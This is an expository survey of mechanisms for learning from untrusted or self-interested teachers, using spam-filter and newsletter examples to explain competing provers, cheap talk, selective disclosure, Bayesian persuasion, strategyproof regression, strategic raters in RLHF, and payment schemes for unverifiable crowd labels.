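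Suppose a mail provider wants to choose the better of two filters, with 95% confidence, if their error rates differ by at least five percentage points. It needs about 3,500 random messages to measure both rates accurately enough. The provider sends these messages to both provers, who label all of them. If the two sets of labels match, they are correct, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the provider checks one disputed message. Whichever prover mislabeled it is dishonest, so the provider uses the other prover's labels for all the messages.

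With competing provers, the provider labels at most one message. It would have had to label all 3,500 by itself, or about 300 with a single prover under the query delegation formula. Competition also catches small lies that query delegation can miss. A single false label among the 3,500 creates a dispute, and the provider exposes the liar by labelling the disputed message.

If the two filters disagree on only ten messages in a million, a random sample of 3,500 will usually contain none of them. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol that lets the learner check a sum too long for it to compute, such as the number of disagreements among 1,048,576 messages.

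1. One prover states the total, along with a separate total for each half of the messages.
2. The learner checks that the two halves add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too.
3. The other prover points to a half that is false, and the first prover divides that half in two.
4. After 20 rounds only one message is left, and the learner checks it directly.

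A lying prover is always caught, because every false total leads to a false total for a smaller set of messages and finally to a false statement about one message. An honest prover passes whichever half the opponent points to. The learner runs the protocol once for each prover and uses a total that passes.

With such sums, the provers can help the learner draw random messages only from those on which the filters disagree. The learner can then choose a filter whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, even if both errors are tiny, and still check the truth only once. Canetti and colleagues note that with a single prover, the learner would have to check almost every possible message. However, the provers' work can grow exponentially with the number of features. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, no general protocol with this guarantee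 can avoid that growth.

The savings also require that the learner can choose which message to check. Suppose it can only get labels for random messages, and the two filters disagree on 0.1% of mail. One filter is always right, but the dishonest prover claims that the other one is. The learner can't detect the lie until it gets a label for a message on which the filters disagree, so it needs on the order of 1,000 labels. If both provers work for the same spammer, they can agree on every false label, and the learner never sees a dispute to check.

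## Teachers who show only the evidence that suits them

A learner with no verified labels may still know what its teacher wants it to believe. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, calling the teacher the "sender" and the learner the "receiver". In their models, the learner knows the teacher's motive and allows for it. How much it can learn depends mainly on whether the teacher can lie and whether the teacher can commit to a way of reporting before knowing the facts.

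Suppose a publisher knows what share of its subscribers want its newsletter. The mail provider doesn't know, and considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The provider gives each newsletter a priority score and wants the score to equal that share.

### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses claims that the learner can't verify and that the teacher loses nothing by making, which economists now call cheap talk. In the standard example, the publisher wants a score that exceeds the true share by a fixed bias b, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual score and the one it wants.

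With b = 0.1, the provider can't rely on exact numbers. If it believed every report, a publisher with a share of 0.5 would report 0.6. If it subtracted 0.1 from every report, the same publisher would report 0.7.

A vaguer report can be truthful. Suppose the publisher can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the provider responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A publisher with a share of 0.3 wants a score of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is equally happy with either. Publishers with lower shares prefer 0.15 and those with higher shares prefer 0.65, so nobody gains by lying. A cut at 0.5 would not work, because the scores would be 0.25 and 0.75. A publisher with a share of 0.45, which wants 0.55, would then claim to be above 0.5 to get the closer score of 0.75.

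The same reasoning applies to any number of ranges. A publisher on the boundary between two ranges has to be indifferent between their midpoints, which requires each range to be 4b wider than the one below it. For b = 0.1, two ranges with widths 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1. Three don't fit, because their widths would have to exceed 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which already add up to more than 1. At b = 1/4, the upper of two ranges would have to be wider than the lower one by 1, so only one range fits and the publisher can convey nothing. For b = 0.01, seven ranges fit, with widths growing from about 0.02 at the bottom to 0.26 at the top.

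The two-range report reduces the provider's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. Letting the publisher set the score would reduce it further, to 0.01, because the error would always be 0.1. But the provider would have to commit to not changing the score, because once it saw the publisher's choice, it would want to subtract 0.1.

These figures are for the most informative outcome. There is always another outcome in which the provider ignores the publisher, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. The limit of 1/4 also assumes a single message. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found that a longer conversation can improve the outcome for biases from 1/8 to 1/√8, or about 0.35. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed that collecting independent information can make the teacher's reports less informative,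 so a provider that runs its own small survey may learn less from the publisher.

### Evidence that the teacher can hide but not forge

Now suppose the publisher has an audited survey that proves the true share. It can show the survey or withhold it, but can't alter it, and it wants the highest possible score. Its interests are further from the provider's than before, but in theory the provider learns the true share.

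If the provider assumes a silent publisher has the average share, 0.5, every publisher above 0.5 shows its survey. The silent publishers then average 0.25, so once the provider realises this, those between 0.25 and 0.5 also do better by showing theirs. The average among those still silent is now 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a publisher with a share of zero has nothing to gain from showing its survey.

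Vague statements don't help the publisher either. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who labels a box "at least six apples". The buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result without following the process round by round. Applied to the newsletter, the proof has three steps:

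1. A publisher can always show its survey, so it never accepts a score below its true share.
2. The provider understands how publishers behave, so the scores it gives are right on average.
3. If no score is below the truth and the average score equals the average truth, every score equals the truth.

The first step requires that showing the survey is free and that the provider can tell if it is forged. Suppose showing it costs the publisher the equivalent of 0.1 points of score. Publishers with shares below 0.2 then stay silent, and the provider gives silent publishers their average, 0.1. A publisher at exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 either way, because showing the survey earns it 0.2 minus the cost of 0.1. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats evidence that nobody can forge and claims that anyone can make for free as two extremes, and places lies that are possible but costly between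 them.

For the second step, the provider must know that the publisher has a survey to hide and which way the publisher wants to influence it, and must draw the right conclusion from the publisher's silence.

### When the learner doesn't know what the teacher has

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would change the share price but not the company's earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

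In the newsletter example, let p be the probability that a publisher has no survey, and assume that it can't prove this. The publishers who do have one hide any share below some threshold T. A publisher exactly at T must be indifferent between showing its survey and staying silent, so T has to equal the average share of all silent publishers. Those without a survey average 0.5, and those hiding one average T/2. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general equation, which for evenly spread shares has the solution

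T = √p/(1 + √p).

If one publisher in ten has no survey, the others hide every share below 0.24. If only one in a hundred has none, the others still hide every share below 0.09. This hurts publishers who really have no survey. In the first case, the provider scores them 0.24, although their true average is 0.5.

Smith suggests that this model fits drug development, where outsiders may not know whether a company has its trial results yet. It fits earnings forecasts less well, since a company almost certainly has some useful information about its own earnings.

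### Ten heads from twenty tosses

A teacher with many pieces of evidence can choose which ones to show. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to examine only k of a seller's N observations. The seller shows the k best, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to believe that a fair coin is biased. The learner initially thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. The teacher tosses it 20 times and shows the learner ten tosses that landed heads. A fair coin lands heads at least ten times in 20 tosses 59% of the time.

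A naive learner treats these as the only ten tosses. Ten heads in a row are 357 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one (0.9^10 against 0.5^10), so this learner is 99.7% sure that the coin is biased.

A learner who knows that the teacher picked the best ten of 20 results reasons differently. The ten heads reveal only that there were at least ten heads in all, which has a probability of 59% with the fair coin and nearly 100% with the biased one. The odds in favour of bias are therefore 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The conclusion depends heavily on the number of tosses:

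| Tosses from which the teacher picked ten heads | Probability that the coin is biased |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% |
| 12 | 97.9% |
| 15 | 86.9% |
| 20 | 63.0% |
| 30 | 50.5% |

With 30 tosses, almost any coin would supply ten heads, so the learner is back where it started.

All of this assumes that the teacher can show only ten results. If the learner knows that the teacher could have shown all 20, it should conclude, by the unravelling argument, that the ten missing results are tails. With ten heads and ten tails, the probability that the coin is biased is about one in 27,000. So the same ten heads can justify near certainty that the coin is biased or near certainty that it is not. The algorithms that tolerated hostile additions of true examples also had an honest random sample, while this learner has only what the teacher selected.

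### Imitating a better dataset

If the learner doesn't know how many tosses there were, the teacher can make a mistake by showing as much good news as possible. Suppose the learner thinks there were either 10 or 20 tosses. A teacher who got 12 heads and 8 tails could show all 12 heads, but this would prove that there were 20 tosses and suggest that the other 8 were tails. If the teacher showed only 10 heads, they would look like a complete record of 10 tosses.

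*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) analyses this strategy for large datasets. The teacher drops observations until the remaining ones have the proportions that a more favourable truth would have produced. This makes the dataset smaller, but the learner can't tell its original size. Gao remarks that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete.

For example, suppose 80% of the votes on a good newsletter are in favour, and 40% of the votes on a bad one. A bad newsletter with 1,000 votes has 400 in favour and 600 against. If its publisher hides 500 of the votes against, 400 in favour and 100 against remain, the same as for a good newsletter with 500 votes.

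If half of all newsletters are good, and half of each kind have 500 votes and the rest 1,000, the provider's conclusions are as follows:

| Newsletter | Votes shown | Provider's belief that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1,000 votes | 800 for, 200 against | 100% |
| Good, 500 votes | 400 for, 100 against | 50% |
| Bad, 1,000 votes | 400 for, 100 against | 50% |
| Bad, 500 votes | 200 for, 300 against | 0% |

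Bad newsletters with many votes gain, while good newsletters with few votes lose even though their publishers disclose everything. Gao proves that this pattern is general. The more uncertain the learner is about the amount of data, the more room teachers have to imitate others. As this uncertainty disappears, the outcome approaches full disclosure.

The provider could therefore protect itself by finding out how many votes each publisher collected, without seeing the votes themselves. If it ran the voting page, it could count the visits and notice when a publisher showed only 500 of its 1,000 votes.

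### Committing to a reporting rule in advance

In the models so far, the teacher decides what to say after seeing the evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the teacher chooses what evidence to produce but must then report the result in full.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run) and must by law report everything it finds. The judge always acquits if there is no evidence, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always finds the truth.

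Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A "guilty" result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge resolves a tie in the prosecutor's favour. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

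The judge already interprets the evidence correctly, so can't avoid this by interpreting it more carefully. Correct reasoning does guarantee that the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all the possible results, equals the initial 30%. A belief that averages 30% can reach 50% at most 60% of the time, so no investigation could get a conviction more often than that.

The three kinds of communication have very different results in this example:

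| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Make any claim | 0% | 70% |
| Hide conclusive evidence but not forge it | 30% | 100% |
| Design the investigation, then report in full | 60% | 70% |

Under the prosecutor's design, the judge is right no more often than with no evidence. The evidence changes many verdicts, but it leads to as many wrongful convictions as correct ones, 30 of each.

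A judge who could commit to a stricter standard would do better. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor would have to design an investigation that implicated at most about three innocent people in every 100 defendants. The judge would then be right about 97% of the time. Like the provider that lets the publisher set its score, this judge must keep a commitment that is tempting to break, because when the evidence shows a 60% chance of guilt, convicting is the better choice in that one case.

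The prosecutor's design also depends on knowing the judge's starting belief. If it is 25% instead of 30%, a "guilty" result from the same investigation leaves the judge only 44% sure, so the judge never convicts. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies the case where the judge knows this number but the prosecutor doesn't.

### Testing whether people are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver had to act on what the sender showed. The researchers also asked both sides for their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers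 were not sceptical enough about silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

In the newsletter example, suppose a trusting provider gives silent publishers a score of 0.5. Everyone below 0.5 then stays silent, and their scores are 0.25 too high on average. If the provider later finds out their true shares, it can lower the score for silence to 0.25. Publishers between 0.25 and 0.5 then start to disclose, and the average overestimate for those still silent falls to 0.125. After five such corrections, each of which requires learning the silent publishers' true shares, the score for silence is below 0.02.

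Frechette (2017) compared cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion in one experimental game. The sender publicly chooses a rule for reporting the colour of a ball. After seeing the ball, the sender can secretly revise the rule, and the receiver then guesses the colour. With probability ρ the message follows the public rule, and otherwise it follows the revised one. At ρ = 1 the sender is fully committed, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. At ρ = 0 the game is cheap talk if the sender can lie about the colour, and disclosure if the sender can only report it truthfully or stay silent.

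In the prosecutor example, persuasion requires a commitment level ρ of at least 57%. A prosecutor who can secretly rewrite the report will always change it to "guilty". If the prosecutor can do this in more than three sevenths of cases (43%), a "guilty" report leaves the judge less than 50% sure of guilt whatever the public rule is, so the judge acquits everyone.

Smith cites research showing that company managers issue bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found among their senders. The managers may fear lawsuits over late disclosure or want a reputation for being open.

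### What competing teachers add

Competition can restore much of the information that unravelling would have revealed. In the earlier example where one publisher in ten has no survey, the provider sees no survey 32% of the time, because publishers also hide every share below 0.24. Suppose a rival publisher wants the newsletter's score as low as possible and independently has a 90% chance of holding the same survey. The rival discloses any share below 0.5, and the publisher discloses any share above it. The provider then sees no survey only when the side that would disclose it doesn't have it, which happens 10% of the time.

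Adding a second teacher can help even if it has the same aim as the first. If two branches of the publisher each independently have a 90% chance of holding the survey, the chance that neither has it is 1%. They can then hide only shares below 0.09. This assumes they don't coordinate, and that each wants the newsletter's score to be high whatever the other does.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding teachers can leave the learner worse off if showing evidence costs money. A teacher with good news expects the others' evidence to move the learner towards the truth anyway, so it gains less by paying to disclose its own. If every teacher reasons this way, each discloses less. When hiding evidence costs money instead, adding teachers helps the learner, because a teacher with bad news expects the others to expose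 it anyway and has less reason to pay to hide it.

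## Labellers with a stake in the resulting model

Suppose a mail provider sets one weekly limit on promotional messages for a whole office and asks three users how many they want. Their true answers are 10, 12 and 20, and each wants the limit as close as possible to their own number. None of them wants to damage the system, but each has a reason to misreport.

If the provider takes the mean, honest answers give a limit of 14, but the third user can raise it to 20 by reporting 38 instead of 20. If the provider takes the median, honest answers give a limit of 12, and the third user can't raise it, because any report above 12 leaves the median at 12 and any report below 12 lowers it.

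The median fits the true answers less well than the mean does. Its squared error (the sum of the squared distances) is 4 + 0 + 64 = 68, while the mean's is 16 + 4 + 36 = 56, the lowest possible.

A learning rule is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is group strategyproof if no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. The approximation ratio, which measures the accuracy lost to this protection, is the rule's error on the true labels divided by the lowest possible error, in the worst case. The ratio is 68/56, or 1.21, for these three users, and it approaches 2 when slightly over half of a large group wants one number and the rest want another.

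A rule that ignores all reports and always sets the limit at 15 is also strategyproof, but it has no worst-case guarantee. If everyone wants 10, the best limit has no error and this rule does, so its ratio is infinite.

### From the median to regression

The median minimises the sum of absolute distances. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extended this idea to regression, where a program predicts a number from known inputs. Each labeller supplies the label for one input and wants the prediction there to match their true label. ERM, which here picks the function with the smallest total error, is group strategyproof if it uses absolute errors and a suitable fixed rule for breaking ties, and if the class of functions it picks from is convex. A convex class contains every mixture of its functions.

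To see why, let f be the fit when a coalition of labellers is honest and g the fit when it lies, and suppose that no liar is worse off under g. We can assume that each liar reports exactly what g predicts, since changing a false label to that value would not change the fit.

1. A small step from f towards g brings each liar's prediction closer to the true label and to the false one, by the same amount.
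2. The step therefore changes the total absolute error equally, whether we count with the true labels or the false ones. Since f is the best fit to the true labels, the step can't reduce either total.
3. Total absolute error is convex, so if a small step towards g doesn't reduce it, going all the way to g doesn't either. On the false labels, f is then as good as g, and the tie-breaking rule picks the same function in both cases. The lie has changed nothing.

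With squared error, the second step fails because a false label has more influence on the fitted model the further it is from the model's prediction. Dekel and colleagues proved that the same problem affects any convex loss that grows faster than linearly, unless the model class can fit all possible labels exactly.

In 2018, Chen and colleagues showed that the absolute-error rule stays group strategyproof if the provider weights the labellers differently or adds a convex penalty for complicated functions. The weights can depend on the public inputs but not on the reports. They proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a squared-error ratio below 2. The best ratio then known for a deterministic strategyproof rule was n, the number of labellers.

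### Weights that lower the price

Suppose the provider predicts how many promotional messages each user wants by multiplying the number of shops the user has bought from by a coefficient β. One user has bought from three shops and wants three messages. Four others have each bought from one shop and want none. Raising β from 0 to 1 would reduce the first user's error by 3 but add 1 to each of the others', so the absolute-error rule gives β = 0. The total squared error is then 9, while least squares gives β = 0.69 and a total of 2.77. If instead one user has bought from 99 shops and wants 99 messages, and a hundred others have each bought from one shop and want none, the absolute-error rule's squared error is about 99 times that of least squares.

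Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) solved this problem with weights based on leverage in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*. A labeller's leverage is how far their least-squares prediction moves when their label rises by one. The rule multiplies each labeller's absolute error by the square root of their leverage. In the five-user example, this gives the first user three times the weight of each of the others. Raising β to 1 now removes 9 from the total weighted error and adds 4, so the rule gives β = 1, with a squared error of 4 and a ratio of 1.44.

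In general, the rule's squared error is at most d + 1 times the lowest possible, however many labellers there are. In this line of work, d is the number of coefficients in the model instead of the VC dimension. Let OPT be the squared error of least squares, and let D be the distance between the rule's predictions and the least-squares predictions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the rule's squared error is OPT + D². Let W be the weighted sum of absolute errors that the rule minimises. Then

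D ≤ W(rule) ≤ W(least squares) ≤ √(d × OPT).

The first inequality holds because an error of size a contributes at most a times the square root of the leverage to D. The second holds because the rule has the smallest W of any fit. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the leverages add up to d. So D² is at most d × OPT, and the total is at most (d + 1) × OPT.

No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every set of inputs. Huang and colleagues credit ChatGPT with deriving the guarantee for the weights they had proposed.

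### Lotteries

A provider can sometimes do better by choosing at random. Suppose it uses the mean half the time and one randomly chosen user's report the other half. If the third user in the first example reports 38 instead of 20, the limit is 6 closer to their true number when the provider uses the mean, which has probability 1/2. It is 18 further away when the provider picks their report, which has probability 1/6. The expected gain and loss are both 3, so the user gains nothing on average by lying.

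The lottery's expected squared error is 84, which is 1.5 times the minimum and also its worst-case ratio. The median has a lower error here, but its worst-case error is twice the minimum.

For larger models, Huang and colleagues draw about half as many labellers as there are coefficients and fit their reports exactly. They use the remaining freedom to minimise the squared error over everyone. A labeller in the draw can't improve on an exact fit, and the others have limited influence. If labellers want to minimise their expected absolute error, this achieves the best possible ratio,

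2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up.

| Coefficients (d) | Best ratio without a lottery | Best ratio with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |

The provider has to know how much labellers mind errors of different sizes. If the third user's loss is the squared error, reporting 21 instead of 20 reduces the expected loss by 1.9 through the mean and increases it by only 0.2 through the draw. Huang and colleagues proved that no lottery can guarantee a ratio below d + 1 for labellers with squared loss.

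### Labellers who judge many examples

Absolute-error ERM can give someone who supplies several labels a reason to misreport them. Suppose one user supplies the labels 0, 0 and 10, another supplies 10 and 10, and the provider fits a single number to all five. The result is the median, 10. The first user would prefer 0, and can get it by changing their 10 to 0.

Dekel and colleagues' remedy is to replace each user's labels with that user's median before fitting. The first user then gets 0 without lying, but the total absolute error is 30 instead of 20. The ratio between these two errors can reach 3, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower maximum. To see why it can't exceed 3, suppose the chosen number is too high. At least half the labels come from users whose median is at or above that number, and at least half of those users' labels are also at or above it. Lowering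 the number therefore moves it away from at least a quarter of all labels and towards at most three quarters.

Choosing between two spam filters works the same way. Suppose the filters disagree on 100 messages. Fifty-one users think filter A is right about 51 of them, while another 49 users think filter B is right about all 100. If each user votes for the filter they agree with more often, A wins, although it makes about 2.8 times as many mistakes as B, counted across all users.

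With three or more filters, strategyproof rules do much worse. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) summarises results from Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012) for n users who all judge the same messages. A deterministic rule can achieve a ratio of 2n − 1, and no deterministic rule can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than n. A randomised rule lowers the ratio to about 3.

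Obeying one fixed user achieves the first guarantee, and obeying a user chosen at random achieves the second. If the chosen user thinks the best overall filter gets k messages wrong, that user's favourite filter differs from it on at most 2k messages. A fixed user may account for all of the best filter's mistakes, but a random one of n users accounts for only 1/n of them on average. For ten users, the guaranteed ratios are 19 and 2.8. The argument requires all users to judge the same messages, because otherwise a filter that suits one user perfectly may be wrong about every message the others care about.

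Coalitions make the problem harder still. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when a filter must flag a fixed number of messages, no rule has a finite ratio if it must also deter lies that help others and leave the liar no worse off.

A provider may have a rough estimate of the right answer. When fitting a single number, Balkanski and Zhu take each user's own median, as before, and add copies of the estimate as extra votes. For any γ above 0 and up to 2, their rule has a ratio of at most 1 + γ if the estimate is perfect and at most 1 + 4/γ however bad it is. With γ = 0.5, the provider adds 60 votes for every 100 labels, and the bounds are 1.5 and 9. This trade-off is optimal, and it also works for two filters. For three or more filters, no deterministic rule can benefit much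 from a good estimate and still limit the harm from a bad one.

### If the provider uses the mean anyway

Common regression methods such as least squares are not strategyproof, so all the labellers may exaggerate at once. Suppose the provider uses the mean and accepts reports from 0 to 30. The three users who want 10, 12 and 20 end up reporting 0, 6 and 30. The mean is then 12, which happens to equal the median of the true answers. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can improve their own result by changing their report.

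If the provider accepts reports up to 60, the users report 0, 0 and 60, and the limit is 20. The third user now gets exactly what they want, and the squared error is 164. In general, the outcome is the median of the n true answers and n + 1 fixed numbers spread evenly over the permitted range. These fixed numbers are 0, 10, 20 and 30 in the first case and 0, 20, 40 and 60 in the second. A provider that has to use the mean should therefore choose the permitted range carefully.

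In *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, Hossain and Shah (2020) proved that, for a broad class of regression methods including least squares, an equilibrium always exists when reports have fixed limits, and every equilibrium gives the same predictions. Some strategyproof rule would also produce these predictions from the true labels. In effect, the provider could exaggerate the labels on the labellers' behalf, leaving them no reason to exaggerate further.

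With n labellers, the equilibrium's squared error can be about n times the minimum when fitting a single number, and the ratio is unbounded for linear regression. The ratio can be large even when the harm is small. Suppose 99 users want a message limit of 100, one wants 99, and the limit is set to the mean of their reports, which can range from 0 to 100. The one user can get a limit of 99 by reporting 0. The squared error is then 100 times the minimum, but the limit is only one message lower than the other 99 users wanted.

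### Evidence that people shade their reports

In a laboratory experiment on regression cited by Huang and colleagues, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2015) found more misreporting under least squares than under the resistant line, a strategyproof method that fits a line using medians of groups of points.

Outside the laboratory, store managers at the fashion chain Zara inflated their stock requests. Their pay depended largely on sales in their own stores. Caro and colleagues, whom Dekel and colleagues quote, suggested that Zara might eventually reward accurate forecasts as well.

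A strategyproof regression rule might not have solved Zara's problem, because such a rule lets managers safely report the number they want the model to predict. A manager who expects to sell 60 but wants a forecast of 100 to get more stock would still report 100.

### Raters who shape a language model

Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function that predicts which answers the raters prefer, then trains the model to produce answers that the function scores highly. A rater who wants the model to favour particular views or styles can try to influence the reward function.

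Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that raters can manipulate existing methods for combining their preferences by misreporting them. One of their examples has two raters and two styles of answer. We can suppose that the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Style A scores 1/2 on both, while style B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest feedback, A has the higher total, 1 against 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins with 3/4. The first rater's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

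One rater can also do much more damage. Suppose most raters mildly prefer one style, while a single rater slightly prefers another that is full of emoji. Nobody cares about emoji, but the single rater claims to love them. That claim can outweigh everyone else's mild preferences and reduce the average benefit from near its maximum to almost zero.

Preventing all such manipulation can sacrifice most of the benefit to raters. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite style that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone, or 9.9 in total. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting, implies that if raters can have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, a deterministic strategyproof rule must always choose one particular rater's favourite, which here has a total value of about 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues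 used this argument to prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible benefit, even with unlimited data or random choice.

They avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for example adding warmth without losing brevity. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. The model then increases features with a positive median and reduces those with a negative one. A rater who already likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, apart from a small effect of estimation error. With n comparisons per rater and d features, this effect is at most of order √(d/n) if the comparisons cover all the features well.

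According to the paper, the shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With ten features and 100 raters, and ignoring constants, each rater would have to make ten million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. The first term relies on the assumption that the median rater's preferences approach the average as the number of raters grows, which may not hold if opinions are skewed. If 60% of raters value emoji at −1 and 40% at +4, the median is −1 and the average is +1, so the method removes emoji although adding them would raise the average benefit. More raters would not change this. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests with real raters.

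Raters can exaggerate even when they only choose between two answers, because the standard model assumes that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. A rater who slightly prefers one kind of answer might pick it 60% of the time. By picking it 69% of the time, the rater reports a preference twice as strong. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in its model of standard RLHF, a rater always gains by exaggerating further, so no best report exists. The incentive disappears if raters always pick the answer they prefer, because their choices then contain no information about how strong their preferences are.

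Raters can also misreport the order of their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as implicitly using something like a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank answer B first, A second and C third, while two others prefer A, then B, then C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two others falsely rank C above B, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

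When the same raters work over many rounds, a platform can adjust their influence as it learns more about them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls such a system truthful if raters gain more influence or payment over the whole period by reporting honestly than by misreporting. A rater who plans to leave after the next round has less reason to care about future influence.

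*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also discusses methods based on payments. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which can charge each person for the harm their report causes to everyone else. In the promotional mail example, suppose the provider sets the limit at the mean report and harm is measured by squared error. Without the third user, the limit would be 11 and the other two would have a total squared error of 2. The third user's honest report raises the limit to 14 and the others' error to 20, so the third user is charged 18. That charge and the third user's own error of 36 add up to 54. Reporting 38 would eliminate the third user's error but raise the charge to 162.

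Dekel and colleagues proved that with such charges, honest reporting is close to optimal for any loss function when the training set is large, and the provider can still use the model with the lowest error. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical. For example, few users would pay a mail provider to say how much advertising they want.

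## Paying for labels that cannot be checked

Most crowd workers want to be paid and don't care what the finished filter blocks. Clicking "wanted" on every message earns them as much as reading each one, unless the customer can tell the difference. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment formulas meant to make careful work pay better, even when the customer never learns the right answers.

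### Hidden test questions

When a customer knows some of the answers, it can hide those messages among a worker's tasks and pay a bonus for each one the worker labels correctly. Suppose a share p of the messages are tests, the bonus is b, and reading a message costs the worker c in time and effort. Reading raises the chance of a correct label from a₀ to a₁. It therefore increases the expected bonus by p × b × (a₁ − a₀), and effort pays if

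p × b × (a₁ − a₀) ≥ c.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derived a general version of this condition. It doesn't depend on other workers' answers, so when it holds, a worker is better off working carefully no matter what the others do.

Suppose reading a message costs a worker 2 cents, careful workers are right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the bonus is 50 cents. Then 10% of the messages have to be tests. But if 80% of mail is wanted, a worker who always clicks "wanted" is right 80% of the time. Reading then adds only ten percentage points, and 40% of the messages have to be tests. The customer can bring this back down to 10% by making half of the tests spam, so that no fixed answer scores above 50%.

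A customer can also use fewer tests and pay a larger bonus for each. In the example, the average bonus stays at 4.5 cents per message, but a worker's pay depends more on luck.

Researchers disagree about whether checking some of the labels is practical. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call random checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. Gao and colleagues point to a system in which students graded each other's work and teaching assistants checked some of the grades. It worked well over three years in a large class. Steinhardt and colleagues note that test questions don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translating a paragraph.

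### Paying workers to agree

Without known answers, the customer can compare workers' labels with each other. In the simplest method, output agreement, the customer pays two workers whenever they give the same label to the same message.

Suppose two careful workers label mail as wanted or unwanted, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two workers who always click "wanted" agree every time, so if workers are paid for agreeing, these two earn more for no work.

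Careful work can still be a Nash equilibrium. If a worker's partner is careful, always clicking "wanted" produces agreement only 74% of the time, and reading raises that by eight percentage points. But if everyone else always clicks "wanted", the best response is to do the same.

When spam is rare, even a worker with a careful partner has a reason to lie. If only 5% of mail is spam, most messages that look like spam to one worker are actually wanted. The partner will call such a message spam only 36% of the time, so the worker earns more on average by answering "wanted".

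In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced a more general approach called peer prediction, which pays workers according to how well their reports predict other workers' reports. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the customer has to know in advance how workers' observations are related. As Dasgupta and Ghosh recount, always answering "good" and always answering "bad" can also be equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than honest reporting.

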